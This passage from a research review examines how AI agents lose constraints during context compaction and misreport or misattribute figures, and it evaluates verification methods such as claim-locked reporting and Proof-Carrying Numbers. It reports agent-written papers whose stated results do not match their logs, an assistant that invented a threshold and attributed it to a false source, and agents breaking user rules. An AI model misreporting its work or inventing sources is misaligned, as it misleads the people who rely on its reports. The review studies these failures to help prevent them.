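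None of the 15 constraints sets a numerical limit, so the 17% doesn't estimate how often a summary loses a spending cap or a maximum dose. Two of the constraints involve numbers, one requiring metric units and the other requiring numbers to be written as words. The rest include asking before sending messages, not opening confidential files and replying in bullet points.

Constraints survived more often when the history was shorter, when they came near its end, or when the user called them important. Their position also affected whether a model followed them. In a multiple-choice test, gpt-oss-120b chose the permitted action in 59% to 71% of cases when it had the full history with the constraint in the first message. Without the constraint, it did so in 46% to 51%. When the constraint came directly after a summary, it did so in at least 93%. Keeping the full history therefore wouldn't have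 been enough to make the model follow the constraint reliably. These results support the earlier advice to show an agent a limit just before it acts.

### Keeping the constraints in a separate list

Wang and colleagues also tested a way to keep constraints from being lost in the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to a list. After compaction, the software appends the list to the summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the constraints, and gpt-oss-120b then chose the permitted action in 93% to 96% of cases.

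Instructing the summariser to keep all constraints helped much less. In the chat test, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The small model's task was easier because it looked for constraints in one message at a time.

The list would need changes to protect numerical limits. The small model reads only user messages, so it would miss a maximum dose in a document that the agent opened itself. Its instructions also exclude background facts and anything that applies only to the current task. The published procedure adds constraints but doesn't describe how to remove them. If a user raises a spending cap from $10,000 to $12,000, the list could contain both amounts, or the model could treat the new cap as a duplicate and leave it out.

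### Good scores and missing rules

Tests of whole tasks can make compaction look harmless. Salle and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex reproduce research papers, rebuild software and train small models. They varied how often compaction happened by starting it at different thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, although GPT-5.4 had about 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at reproducing research papers when compaction was frequent, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60.

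The software task had three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but many summaries left the rules out:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
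| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

On average, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Part of this increase probably comes from the mix of models. The GPT models lost more rules from the start, and they account for most of the later summaries because they compacted far more often than Claude Opus 4.6.

Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the files on the agent's disk. An agent that has forgotten what it programmed can reread its code, but it can't reread a rule that appeared only in the conversation. The same should apply to numbers. A retry limit in a configuration file survives compaction as long as the agent rereads the file, while one that a user mentioned in passing may not.

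The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 constraints from users. Summaries kept 81% of them, a far higher share than in CONPACT. These constraints concerned the work in progress, whereas those in CONPACT were unrelated to the conversations around them. The summaries lost 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of the rules on what to leave alone.

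One category, exact values, includes timeouts, port numbers, file paths and function names. Among the constraints that became relevant again after compaction, the summaries had lost 5 of 42 exact values (12%) and 13 of 51 rules about how to work or what to leave alone (25%). This is the closest evidence on numerical limits in real sessions, and it suggests that these limits survive better than other rules. But the sample is small, and the agents violated 8 of the 37 exact values that the summaries had kept.

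It is still unclear whether losing a rule leads to more violations. In the coding sessions, agents violated 29% of the lost rules that became relevant again and 19% of the preserved ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule on the software task, it usually did so before the first compaction.

### Dates and hedges

A summary can also keep an event but lose its date. In *The Sleeping Agent* (Kyrkewood, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 summarised parts of ten long conversations. The prompt listed facts, causes, decisions and plans as things to include, but not dates. Only 3% of 952 dates, times and durations survived word for word. In one example, a speaker had attended a support group on 7 May and talked for about ten minutes. The summary kept the group and the topic but left out the date and the duration.

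Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to preserve all dates, times, durations and ages verbatim raised the share of time expressions that survived verbatim to 62%. Correct answers to questions about when something happened rose from 16% to 47%, and answers to other questions got no worse. Naming the type of detail seems to work better than a general request for accuracy, which made summaries of research less careful when Peters and Chin-Yee tested it. But more than a third of the time expressions still didn't survive verbatim, and a summary could drop the month from a spending cap in the same way.

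Summaries can also drop the words that show how certain a figure is. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two forms, with the uncertainty either in brackets after the claim or in a labelled field such as "CERTAINTY: unverified". Models then compressed eight notes into 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the uncertainty for 30% of the claims with a field and 14% of those with brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 56% and 41%, respectively. Making the remark in brackets longer didn't help. An agent that records an estimated cost of $4,000 should therefore put "estimate" in its own labelled field.

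Models can drop hedges even when they don't have to shorten the text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite sentences from research papers and X-ray reports. Most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a statement sound more certain as to make it sound less certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from X-ray reports, 20% sounded more certain after one round and 40% after five. Removing randomness by always choosing the most probable token made the problem worse, although less randomness had reduced the loss of facts in the translation relays.

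### Summaries of summaries

After a second compaction, the new summary is usually based on the first one and the work since then. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, compared this with writing each summary from the full record. In both versions of the test, eight agents took turns playing each of 56 small text games with hidden rules, and each agent received only a note of up to 300 characters from its predecessor. In one version, the agent writing a note had seen the previous note and its own game. In the other, it could also read the records of all earlier games.

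Access to the full record recovered much of the score lost relative to a single agent that remembers everything. In the ten games where each model lost the most, it recovered 70% of the loss for gpt-6.1-sol and 82% for gpt-6-astra. Choosing the games with the largest losses may exaggerate this effect. Over all 56 games, access recovered about 61% of the loss for gpt-6.1-sol. In the games graded for this comparison, gpt-6.1-sol also stated 47% of the rules correctly in its notes with access, compared with 24% without it.

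Telling the writer to revise the previous note, or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, made little difference. But a longer note, with 1,500 characters instead of 300, raised gpt-6.1-sol's average score in the ten hardest games from 1.65 to 3.83 out of 5.

Rules about quantities disappeared from the notes no more often than other rules. But the agents had to discover these rules by playing, and some rules became clear only after several games. A user states a spending cap directly, so the first summary can include it. The more relevant figure for such limits is how often a correct statement survived from one note to the next, which was 89% of the time for gpt-6.1-sol and 87% for gpt-6-astra. A model writing a later summary can restore a limit that an earlier one dropped if it has the full record. Liu recommends storing that record outside the context window and giving it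 to whichever model writes the next summary.

### Finding out where a value was lost

An agent may give the wrong limit because the summary left out or changed the value, because the memory held the right value but failed to supply it, or because the agent received the value and ignored it. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, separate these causes by asking the same question three times. The agent first uses its memory as usual, then receives the relevant entries from that memory without having to search for them, and finally receives the relevant passages from the original conversations.

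Suppose an agent gives an outdated spending cap of $10,000 when the current one is $12,000. If the second test produces $12,000, the search was at fault. If only the third test does, the memory had lost the new cap or recorded it badly. If the agent still answers $10,000 when given both messages, it has failed to recognise which cap is current, so a better summary won't help.

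## Audits of finished reports and records from working systems

Auditors work backwards from a finished report to the files or web pages behind it. The system itself made any errors they find, unlike in the experiments that planted wrong figures. But nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the auditors have to judge where each number came from.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) audited research papers written by AI agents. The papers come from *Into the Unknown*, a 2026 benchmark in which nine agents each tried to write follow-ups to 15 recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. The agents ran their own experiments and submitted their working files with each paper. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then judged whether each paper accurately described the work. Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed.

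The judge rarely found signs of cheating, although commentators often call such failures fabrication. Submissions failed 1% of the checks for hard-coded results, 52% of the checks on whether the paper matched the code, and 38% of the checks on whether its numbers were traceable. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Another reported ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times.

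Annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions to trace where each came from. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the other 211, 158 matched a recorded result for the quantity the paper described, 47 appeared in the agent's files only as a value for something else, and 6 had no source that the annotators could find in the files. After adjustment for how the researchers drew the sample, about 81% of the numbers without a matching result were ones that the files recorded as something else.

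| Error | Number in the paper | The same number in the agent's files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong statistic | an error of 0.045 for the proposed method | a standard deviation from a different run |
| Wrong method | a fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | the fidelity of the baseline |
| Wrong aggregation | an average over three runs | the result of a single run |
| Wrong condition | an error of 0.144 for one version of the experiment | the error of another version |
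| Unrelated line | a multiplier of 1.57 | a duration of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | a result of 0.1000 | a value in a configuration file |

If a paper reports the baseline's fidelity as the new method's, readers cannot tell whether the new method is better, even though every digit is correct.

### Chance matches

Some of the 47 numbers may have been invented and matched something by chance, because an agent's working files can contain thousands of numbers. For example, a multiplier of 1.57 probably has nothing to do with a step that took 1.57 seconds.

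Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how easily such matches occur. They changed each of 1,351 numbers by seven units in its last digit, which turns 0.4583 into 0.4590, and searched the agents' files for the results. Of these deliberately wrong values, 88% matched an entry. So did 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers in the papers (94%). If the agents had invented all 53, about 47 would probably still have matched an entry, and the annotators might have labelled most of those as wrong-source.

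The other examples are more convincing. The fidelity of 0.9992 matches another fidelity from the same project to four digits, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But an agent may also have calculated a number correctly while writing and never saved it, and the annotators would have labelled that number wrong-source if its digits occurred elsewhere. Misattribution clearly happens in these papers, but the 81% figure is probably too high.

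Chance matches are so common that a search for the digits would miss most invented numbers as well as misattributed ones. In the two samples the annotators labelled, such a search missed 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

### Comparing the words around a number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether a matching number in the files has the right label. For each number in a paper, it collects the words nearby, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. It then finds every matching number in the result files and collects the words in that entry's label and file path. The score for each match is

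s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where C is the set of words from the paper and E the set from the file. If the paper supplies four words and the file five, and they have three in common, the two sets contain six different words and the score is 3 / (√6 × √4), or 0.61. The program requires at least 0.12.

A high score can still be a coincidence when a file contains many similar results. The program therefore repeats the search with ten slightly different values as decoys. For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. If any decoy scores as high as the real number, the program doesn't certify the number.

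One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for its encoder. That value matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program rejected the number. The annotators agreed with both decisions.

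The program certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. The researchers had fixed its main settings before they labelled any numbers, and it did equally well on papers set aside for a final test (27 of 29). But it certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper from this benchmark. Most of the uncertified numbers were traceable too (72% in the first sample and 57% in the second), so treating them as wrong would reject more traceable numbers than untraceable ones.

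The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence that the annotators had seen. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. The program accepted only 7 of all 53 unsupported numbers, mostly because it accepts fewer numbers of any kind. Among the 129 numbers not used for tuning, 89% of those that each method accepted were traceable. Using both methods worked best, as 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

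The program would need changes before it could protect limits. It ignores whole numbers, because most of them are counts or years, so it would never check a retry limit of 7 or a spending cap of $500. It also compares words without distinguishing maximums from minimums. If a file labels 0.15 only as a dose, "no more than 0.15" and "at least 0.15" would probably get similar scores.

### Which agent introduced the error

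The audit of research papers compares each paper with its files but doesn't follow a number from one agent to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does follow numbers between agents, in deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Typically, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

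Hirsch and colleagues ran three open-source systems on 20 questions and looked for sentences in the final reports that needed a citation but had none that supported them. They used GPT-5-mini to compare each of these sentences with the material received by the agent that wrote it, usually the orchestrator. If the sentence followed from that material and had the right citations, they repeated the check on the agent that had supplied the supporting passage, and so on until they found an error or reached the original web page.

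| System | Sentences with adequate citations | Errors attributed to the orchestrator | Errors that were unsupported statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

The test behind the second column of percentages tends to attribute errors to the last agent, because it checks the agents from last to first and stops at the first one with a fault. Suppose a researcher invents a growth rate and cites a web page for it, and the orchestrator repeats the growth rate without the citation. The test attributes the error to the orchestrator for omitting the citation and stops before checking the researcher. In AI-Q, 70.8% of the researcher's sampled sentences contained a mistake, compared with 30.9% of the orchestrator's, yet the test attributed only 14.8% of the errors in the final reports to the researcher.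 The orchestrator also doesn't use everything in the notes, which may explain part of this. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors where the orchestrator did something wrong, and some of those sentences may already have been wrong when they reached it.

The study doesn't count numbers separately, and it leaves out tables, which likely contain many of a report's figures. Most errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent concerned citations, so the statements may have been correct. In one example, a report gave average durations of 10 and 27 months for two parts of central banks' reserves. Both figures matched the researcher's notes, but the report cited a different World Bank document than the notes did. In another, a researcher wrote that a $1 billion investment by the consulting firm PwC was about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release gives the $1 billion figure but not the percentage,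 which came from sources the researcher didn't cite.

The numbers in these examples survived without an accurate record of their sources. A later stage that looks for the 0.5% in the press release won't find it, and may reject a correct figure. More seriously, TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly attached precise statistics to sources that didn't contain them. All of TrajectoryKit's agents used gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model than the other two systems used for their orchestrators.

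Agents that condensed one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, with error rates of 0.9% to 14.9%. AI-Q's searcher also summarized several documents at once, and 62% of the sampled sentences in those summaries had errors. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the researcher's notes, which is a form of re-grounding. On 50 questions, the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The standard errors were 2 to 4 percentage points, so neither gain is certain.

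### Why an audit doesn't give a general error rate

The weighted results of Alfaqeeh and colleagues imply that roughly a quarter of the numbers in their first sample of agent-written papers lack support, and roughly a third in their second. The unweighted share, 53 of 211 numbers (25%), is too low for the papers they sampled because they deliberately included more certified numbers than a random sample would contain.

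Even the weighted figures apply only to these agents and tasks. When the researchers ran their program on 99 submissions, it certified 76% and 63% of the numbers from the two OpenAI agents but only 8% to 17% of those from the other seven, so an average over all nine would describe none of them well. It would describe a pipeline that copies doses from a two-page sheet even less well, because that task is much easier than reporting hours of experiments from thousands of recorded results.

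The choice of judge also affects the result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same criteria, and it passed 12 where the benchmark's judge had passed 6. Each judge's verdicts rarely changed when it graded a submission more than once, so a consistent verdict isn't necessarily correct. The benchmark's judge also rated the Opus 5.5 agent's papers almost as highly as those by OpenAI's second agent, although the program certified only 14% of the numbers in the Opus 5.5 agent's papers. The judge applied about 2.4 traceability criteria per paper, mostly to headline results, so it may have missed problems in less prominent numbers.

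Human experts also make mistakes when they check reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports about their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. When they later reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI systems, their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds. Checking most of these claims required searching the research literature, which is harder than finding a number in a folder of results.

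In the audit of agent-written papers, the two annotators, who were also study authors, gave the same label to 45 of 48 numbers. But when the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all to wrong-source. The original count of misattributed numbers may therefore be somewhat low, even if some of the matches were due to chance.

### An air-quality reading and the wrong limit

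A single case from a developer's notes or a news report can prove that a certain failure happens and, if the records are good enough, show how. It can't show how often the failure happens, because nobody counted the times the system got the number right, and people are more likely to publish a spectacular failure than a dull one.

Messi, Pärn and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems*, describe an assistant that answers questions about the air in a university building in Abu Dhabi. In an early version, the language model compared sensor readings with published limits. The developers recorded several errors, including ones about PM2.5 (fine particles) and VOCs (volatile organic compounds, which are gases from sources such as paint):

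| The assistant's answer | What the data showed |
| --- | --- |
| PM2.5 of 17.2 μg/m³ is above the US daily standard | The US standard is 35; the reading exceeded the World Health Organization's guideline of 15 |
| VOCs are at 0.64 ppm, below the threshold of 0.8 ppm | The reading was 1.25 ppm and the threshold 0.102 ppm |
| An air-quality score of 0 is consistent with low pollution | 0 is the worst possible score |
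| VOCs at 0.08 ppm exceed a guideline of 0.061 ppm; in the next answer, the same level is acceptable | The model had received the guideline for only one of the two answers |

In the first answer, the reading is correct and does exceed a limit, but the assistant names the wrong limit. A building manager could conclude that the air violated a US standard when the reading was about half the level it allows. The second answer is more dangerous because both numbers are invented and the assistant reports a level twelve times the threshold as safe.

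The developers then told the model to cite the source of every limit. It responded with a VOC threshold of 0.07 ppm and attributed it to a real building standard, but the threshold didn't exist in their records. This is only one recorded answer, but it shows that asking a model for sources can produce a false source.

In the final version, ordinary code looks up the limit and makes the comparison, and the model only explains the result. The code compares two values only if they have the same unit. If several limits apply, it uses the strictest. If none has the right unit, it reports that it can't rate the reading. Choosing the strictest limit is a policy decision, and a reading of 17.2 would pass if the developers had chosen the US standard instead.

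Messi and colleagues present these errors as the reason for their design, not as the results of a controlled test. They haven't measured how often the early version was wrong or whether the new one is better. The model was a compressed version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, so a stronger model might have made fewer of these mistakes. In the last example, however, the software failed to supply a guideline, so a stronger model would also have had none to apply.

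### Shift logs with missing sections

A report can also fail because the figures never reach it. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarized industrial shift logs for the next crew and for compliance checks. The prototype used a single model call to process the whole log and generate the whole structured summary. Every summary was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. A crew could find no pending tasks in a summary even though the previous shift had recorded some.

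The developers checked every field of the summary and found that the log already contained the values for more than half of them, including times, severity levels and entry numbers. In the new version, software copies those values, and the model only makes decisions that require interpretation, such as how to classify an event. Each decision includes a log entry number, which the software uses to attach the decision to the right record. If the model returns a severity level that differs from the one in the log, the software keeps the original and records the discrepancy.

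At first, 47% of the summaries from the new version met the requirements. All the failures came from shifts where the operator had logged no system conditions, so the software left sections empty. The developers had it write in those sections what it had examined and that it had found nothing. After these changes, the share rose to 73% and then to 100%.

Part of this improvement is therefore a better way to report that nothing happened. This is useful because an empty section could mean either a quiet shift or a lost record. Similarly, for a limit, "the source sets no maximum dose" should lead to a different action than a blank field.

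Nobody checked whether the figures in the original prototype's summaries were correct, so the 0% does not measure how often numbers were altered. The tests used only synthetic logs, including 15 in the evaluation of the new version. The copied fields matched their source in every test, which is a stronger result but an expected one, because software copies those values without calling the model.

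### Contracts worth $34 million

The clearest government case comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported in June 2025 that an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency had built an AI tool to find contracts the VA could cancel. In the first step, a model extracted details from each contract, such as its total value. In the second, a model decided whether the contract was essential. The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

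Together, those valuations total more than $37 billion. ProPublica also analysed the tool's code and prompts, and found several causes for its wrong amounts. Some documents were outdated versions with a much higher value, so the model may have correctly copied a figure that no longer applied. In other cases it took an irrelevant number from the page. The tool also read only the first 10,000 characters of each document. None of this fully explains why so many contracts received the same value, and that repetition suggests many of the errors had a common source.

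Several of the amounts that ProPublica calls hallucinated came from misattribution or a change of period. A check that looked for the number in the contract would have accepted them. Comparing the amounts with the public database of federal spending, which lists the correct values, would have been much more effective. Experts told ProPublica that the tool didn't need to extract the amounts at all.

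It is unclear how much harm the wrong amounts did. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them. But the reasons in the model's output were mostly that a service wasn't direct patient care or that staff could do the work themselves. The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, acknowledged the errors and said department staff later corrected them. The department said its employees review each contract several times before cancelling it. The case shows that a working system produced over a thousand wrong amounts, but not that any of them led to a cancellation. The models were also already old in 2025.

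### A balance mistaken for a purchase

In February 2026, an AI agent accidentally gave away about $450,000 because it misinterpreted a correct number. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's developer, who writes as pashpashpash, describes the incident. The developer had given the agent a cryptocurrency wallet and a social media account. The agent had begun regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of a certain token and sending it to people who asked for money.

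A technical error then made the agent's session unusable, and the developer had to start a new one. The agent read its old conversations and resumed the habit. When someone asked for about $320, it bought roughly $300 worth of the token and saw a balance of 52 million tokens. It assumed it had just bought the whole balance and sent all of it. Nearly all of those tokens were already in the wallet before the purchase, as a gift from the token's creator.

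The agent had known about the gift in the old session but had never saved it to its memory files. Its software normally prompts it to save important information before compaction, but the session crashed before reaching that point. The agent learned from the old conversations what it used to do, but it didn't work out from them what the wallet had held before the purchase.

This explanation comes only from the developer, who stood to gain from the publicity because the trading that followed earned fees for the agent's wallet. But the error is plausible and would pass many checks. The balance was accurate, current, in the right unit and taken directly from the wallet, so reading it again would have returned the same 52 million. To catch the mistake, the software would have had to subtract the balance before the purchase from the balance after it, or compare the value of the transfer with the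 $320 the person had asked for.

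## Methods that check or bind numbers, and how far they reach

Software can do arithmetic for a language model, insert figures from a database, keep facts in fixed fields, or compare the model's text with its source before anyone reads it. These methods work well against wrong digits but much less well against a correct figure in the wrong place, which was the most common number error in the audits of financial summaries and agent-written papers.

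### Calculating with code

In code-based calculation, the model writes a formula or a short program, and a computer runs it. For the 14 kg child, the model would write 0.15 × 14 and the computer would return 2.1.

In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) gave models financial calculations such as margins and growth rates. Mistral-7B got 29 of 100 right, Ministral 3 8B got 72 of 100, and gpt-5 got 49 of 50. Mistral-7B reported a 6.83% increase for a figure that fell from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion, a 9.44% decline. Python also produced the reference answers, so its 100% score isn't a finding. The strongest models of December 2026 would probably make few such errors, though code remains far cheaper and faster.

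The model still has to write the correct program. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 200 problems from GSM-hard, a set of school math problems with awkward numbers. GPT-4 solved 64% when it calculated in text and 79.5% when it wrote a program. The computer runs a program exactly, so the remaining failures must come from the programs or from faulty reference answers.

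Arithmetic also causes few errors in working agents. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model sort 190 wrong answers by financial agents according to their earliest cause. It attributed two to arithmetic, signs or accounting identities, and 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, but the gap is very large. One agent correctly calculated −27 + 21 = −6 and then reported an increase of $6 million, an error that running the sum as code would not have prevented.

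### Placeholders instead of digits

The main proposal by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues is SymGen. The model receives the data as named fields and, wherever a value belongs, writes the field's name instead of the value. Software then replaces each name with its value. For example, a model could write "The maximum is {limit_under_50kg}", and the software would insert "0.15 mg/kg per dose".

The researchers tested this on 20 basketball games and judged that the placeholders named the right field 99.8% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 99.5% with GPT-4. Writing ordinary text first and then searching the data for matching values found the right field only 35% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 46% with GPT-4, probably because many statistics in a game share the same value.

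The placeholders also let readers hover over a number to see its source. In a study with 60 people, some summaries contained a planted error, a placeholder that pointed to another field with a similar value. People who could view the sources reached a decision 20% faster on average, but they were no better at finding the errors. Apparently, a visible source doesn't help much with finding such errors unless the reader checks whether it is the right one.

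The model still writes the words around each placeholder. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, studied this with summaries of clinical trials by kimi-k2.6 and deepseek-v4-pro. In one method, the model chose the values and a template put them into sentences, but this did not reduce errors in the direction of the result. Among the reports that stated a clear direction, 17 of 119 (14.3%) had it backwards, such as an increase where the trial found a decrease, compared with 14 of 117 (12%) when the model wrote ordinary text.

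Their own method, claim-locked reporting, fixes the source, numbers, direction and permitted strength of each claim before the model writes any prose. Software then writes out the fixed parts, and the model adds only connecting sentences. None of 116 reports reversed the direction, but this was almost guaranteed because the software copied a direction that was already correct in the data. This is still a good reason to store "no more than" in its own field instead of trusting a model to write it.

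Claim-locked reporting also made the choice of numbers more stable. When Fan and colleagues repeatedly generated brain-imaging reports from the same data, the numbers overlapped by 61.1% across template reports and 98.5% across claim-locked reports. If a template lets the model choose which numbers to include, a limit can appear in one report and be missing from the next.

### Facts under a fixed schema

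With a schema, developers can require every record to include certain fields, such as a limit, and software rejects a record that lacks any of them. Petrov and colleagues' xmemory system uses this approach. It identifies the objects in a text, then the fields that apply to each object, then the values. It checks the results and repeats steps that fail. A schema can also mark values that the model must never guess, so that "unknown" becomes a valid entry.

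In their example, a user tried the database Postgres, found it too slow and switched to Redis. The record lists Redis as active and Postgres as rejected, so a later stage doesn't have to work out from the conversation which one applies. A raised spending cap could be recorded the same way, with $12,000 as active and $10,000 as superseded.

On a memory test, xmemory had an F1 score of 97.1%, compared with 80.2% to 87.2% for other systems. It did less well on a separate test of extracting facts into the schema, with 90.4% accuracy for objects and 62.7% for outputs, which suggests that over a third of the outputs contained some error. Both results come from the system's developers.

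Software can easily detect an empty field, but it can't tell from the schema alone that a maximum dose of 0.25 should be 0.15. The small model in Zeng's relay likewise produced valid JSON that contained wrong facts.

### A second model or a solver

A second model can check a number in the text against the source. Unlike most software checks, it may also detect a dropped condition or a reversed limit, but the results so far are poor.

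*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) tested such a judge on questions about company filings. On a set of 67 questions, it accepted nine wrong answers by GPT-5.5. The published rates imply that it accepted 66 of the 67 answers and caught only one of the ten errors. On another set of 403 questions, it accepted at least 400 answers, 31 of them wrong. A judge that approves nearly everything still looks accurate when most of the answers are right.

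Judges can also be too strict. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 247 correct answers on a set of 600 questions.

VeriFin replaces the judge's opinion with a calculation. It uses XBRL, a format in which US companies label each figure in a filing with its concept, period and unit. A model first proposes which figures and which formula the question requires. Software then looks up the figures in the filing and confirms the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions. A solver calculates the expected value e and accepts the answer a if

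|e − a| ≤ τ

where τ is half a unit in the last digit that the filing reports. Apple's operating expenses for 2025, for example, were 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151 million dollars. With figures in whole millions, τ is 0.5 million, so an answer of $62.2 billion fails even though it is a reasonable rounding. If the software can't establish a figure or the formula, VeriFin abstains.

VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong across six answering models and three sets of questions. Of GPT-5.5's answers to the 67 questions, it accepted 34 correct ones, rejected six correct ones and abstained on 20. The largest test favored the method, because Hall and colleagues built its 600 questions from the same calculation rules that VeriFin reads in the filings.

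Rejections can also help a model correct itself. Qwen3-30B fixed 46.3% of its rejected answers on the first attempt when VeriFin told it which figure or formula was in conflict, and 6.5% when it received only a general request to try again. The two groups contained different cases, so this comparison is rough.

FinVerify extends the approach to longer answers by agents, and treats a mismatch in period, unit, scale or entity as a violation. Among 357 such answers, it accepted 21 of the 190 wrong ones, while a judge accepted 120. But it accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers, compared with 155 for the judge, so people would have to review many more correct answers. The judge also didn't have the filing tables that FinVerify used. Where the only evidence was a short passage and a table, the two methods' precision differed by at most four percentage points.

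### Checking against the wrong source

Any check can fail if it relies on the same faulty source as the text it checks. Rajpurohit and colleagues changed one figure in each of 60 passages by 18% to 27% and asked Mistral-7B about it. Comparing the answers with the altered passages flagged 35% of the answers, and comparing them with the original passages flagged 77%. The 77% is an upper limit, since a system in use can't be sure of having an unaltered copy. Asking the model five times didn't help, because its answers agreed with each other about as often when the passage was altered as when it was not.

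Even with unaltered passages, the test scored half of the answers as wrong, and neither comparison flagged any of these. The wrong figures presumably appeared elsewhere in the passage, although the researchers say their method of extracting figures caused some of the apparent errors.

Their own software made a similar mistake. A user asked how NVIDIA's revenue had changed, and the answer gave $7.10 billion, up 7.6%. Python had calculated both figures and the validator found both in its notes, but they came from a sample file about AMD.

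### Proof-Carrying Numbers

The methods so far act while a system writes or reviews a text, but some software only scores the finished report. The score in *Nomad* (2026) depends on whether each number appears in a nearby citation or, failing that, in any other citation in the report, so it would count many misattributed numbers as supported. Other methods act just before a reader sees the text. In *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026), software replaces a table value with dashes unless the value is within 1% of a recorded measurement. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) describes a stricter rule: a number must match the specific tool call, field or run it refers to. Files the model wrote don't count as evidence, so a model can't use them to confirm its own figure.

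The most fully specified design of this kind is Proof-Carrying Numbers, a protocol by Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a researcher at the World Bank. It begins with a claim record for each figure in a trusted database:

⟨claim ID, indicator, entity, time, value, unit, metadata⟩

For economic growth in the Philippines, the record is

⟨clm_7ef6, GDP growth, Philippines, 2024, 5.7, %, metadata⟩

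The model receives these records and wraps each number it writes in a tag with the claim's ID. The tag can also name a matching rule. Before the text appears on screen, a program looks up the claim and compares the two values. There are four matching rules, where v is the displayed number and s the value in the record:

| Rule | The number passes if | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | v = s | 5.7 for 5.7 |
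| Rounded to d decimals | round(v) = round(s), both to d decimals | 6 for 5.7, if d = 0 |
| Alias | v × k = s for a permitted scale k, such as 1,000 | 5.7 thousand for 5,700 |
| Tolerance | v is between s − m and s + m, and the text has a word such as "about" | "about 5.9" for 5.7, if m is 5% of s |

In the tolerance rule, the margin m is the larger of a fixed amount δ and a share ρ of the value's size. A policy determines which rules apply. Solatorio suggests matching drug doses exactly and economic growth to one decimal place.

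A number that passes the comparison gets a visible mark, one that fails gets a warning, and one without a tag appears with neither. The program that displays the text adds the marks, so a model can't make a number look verified by writing a tick next to it.

The paper proves several properties of this design:

- **Soundness:** every marked number matches some claim under the policy.
- **Completeness:** every correctly tagged number that satisfies the policy gets a mark.
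- **Fail-closed behavior:** a number with no tag, an unknown ID or a failed comparison gets no mark.
- **Monotonicity:** a stricter policy can only remove marks, never add them.
- **Robustness to spoofing:** symbols or words in the model's text can't create a mark.

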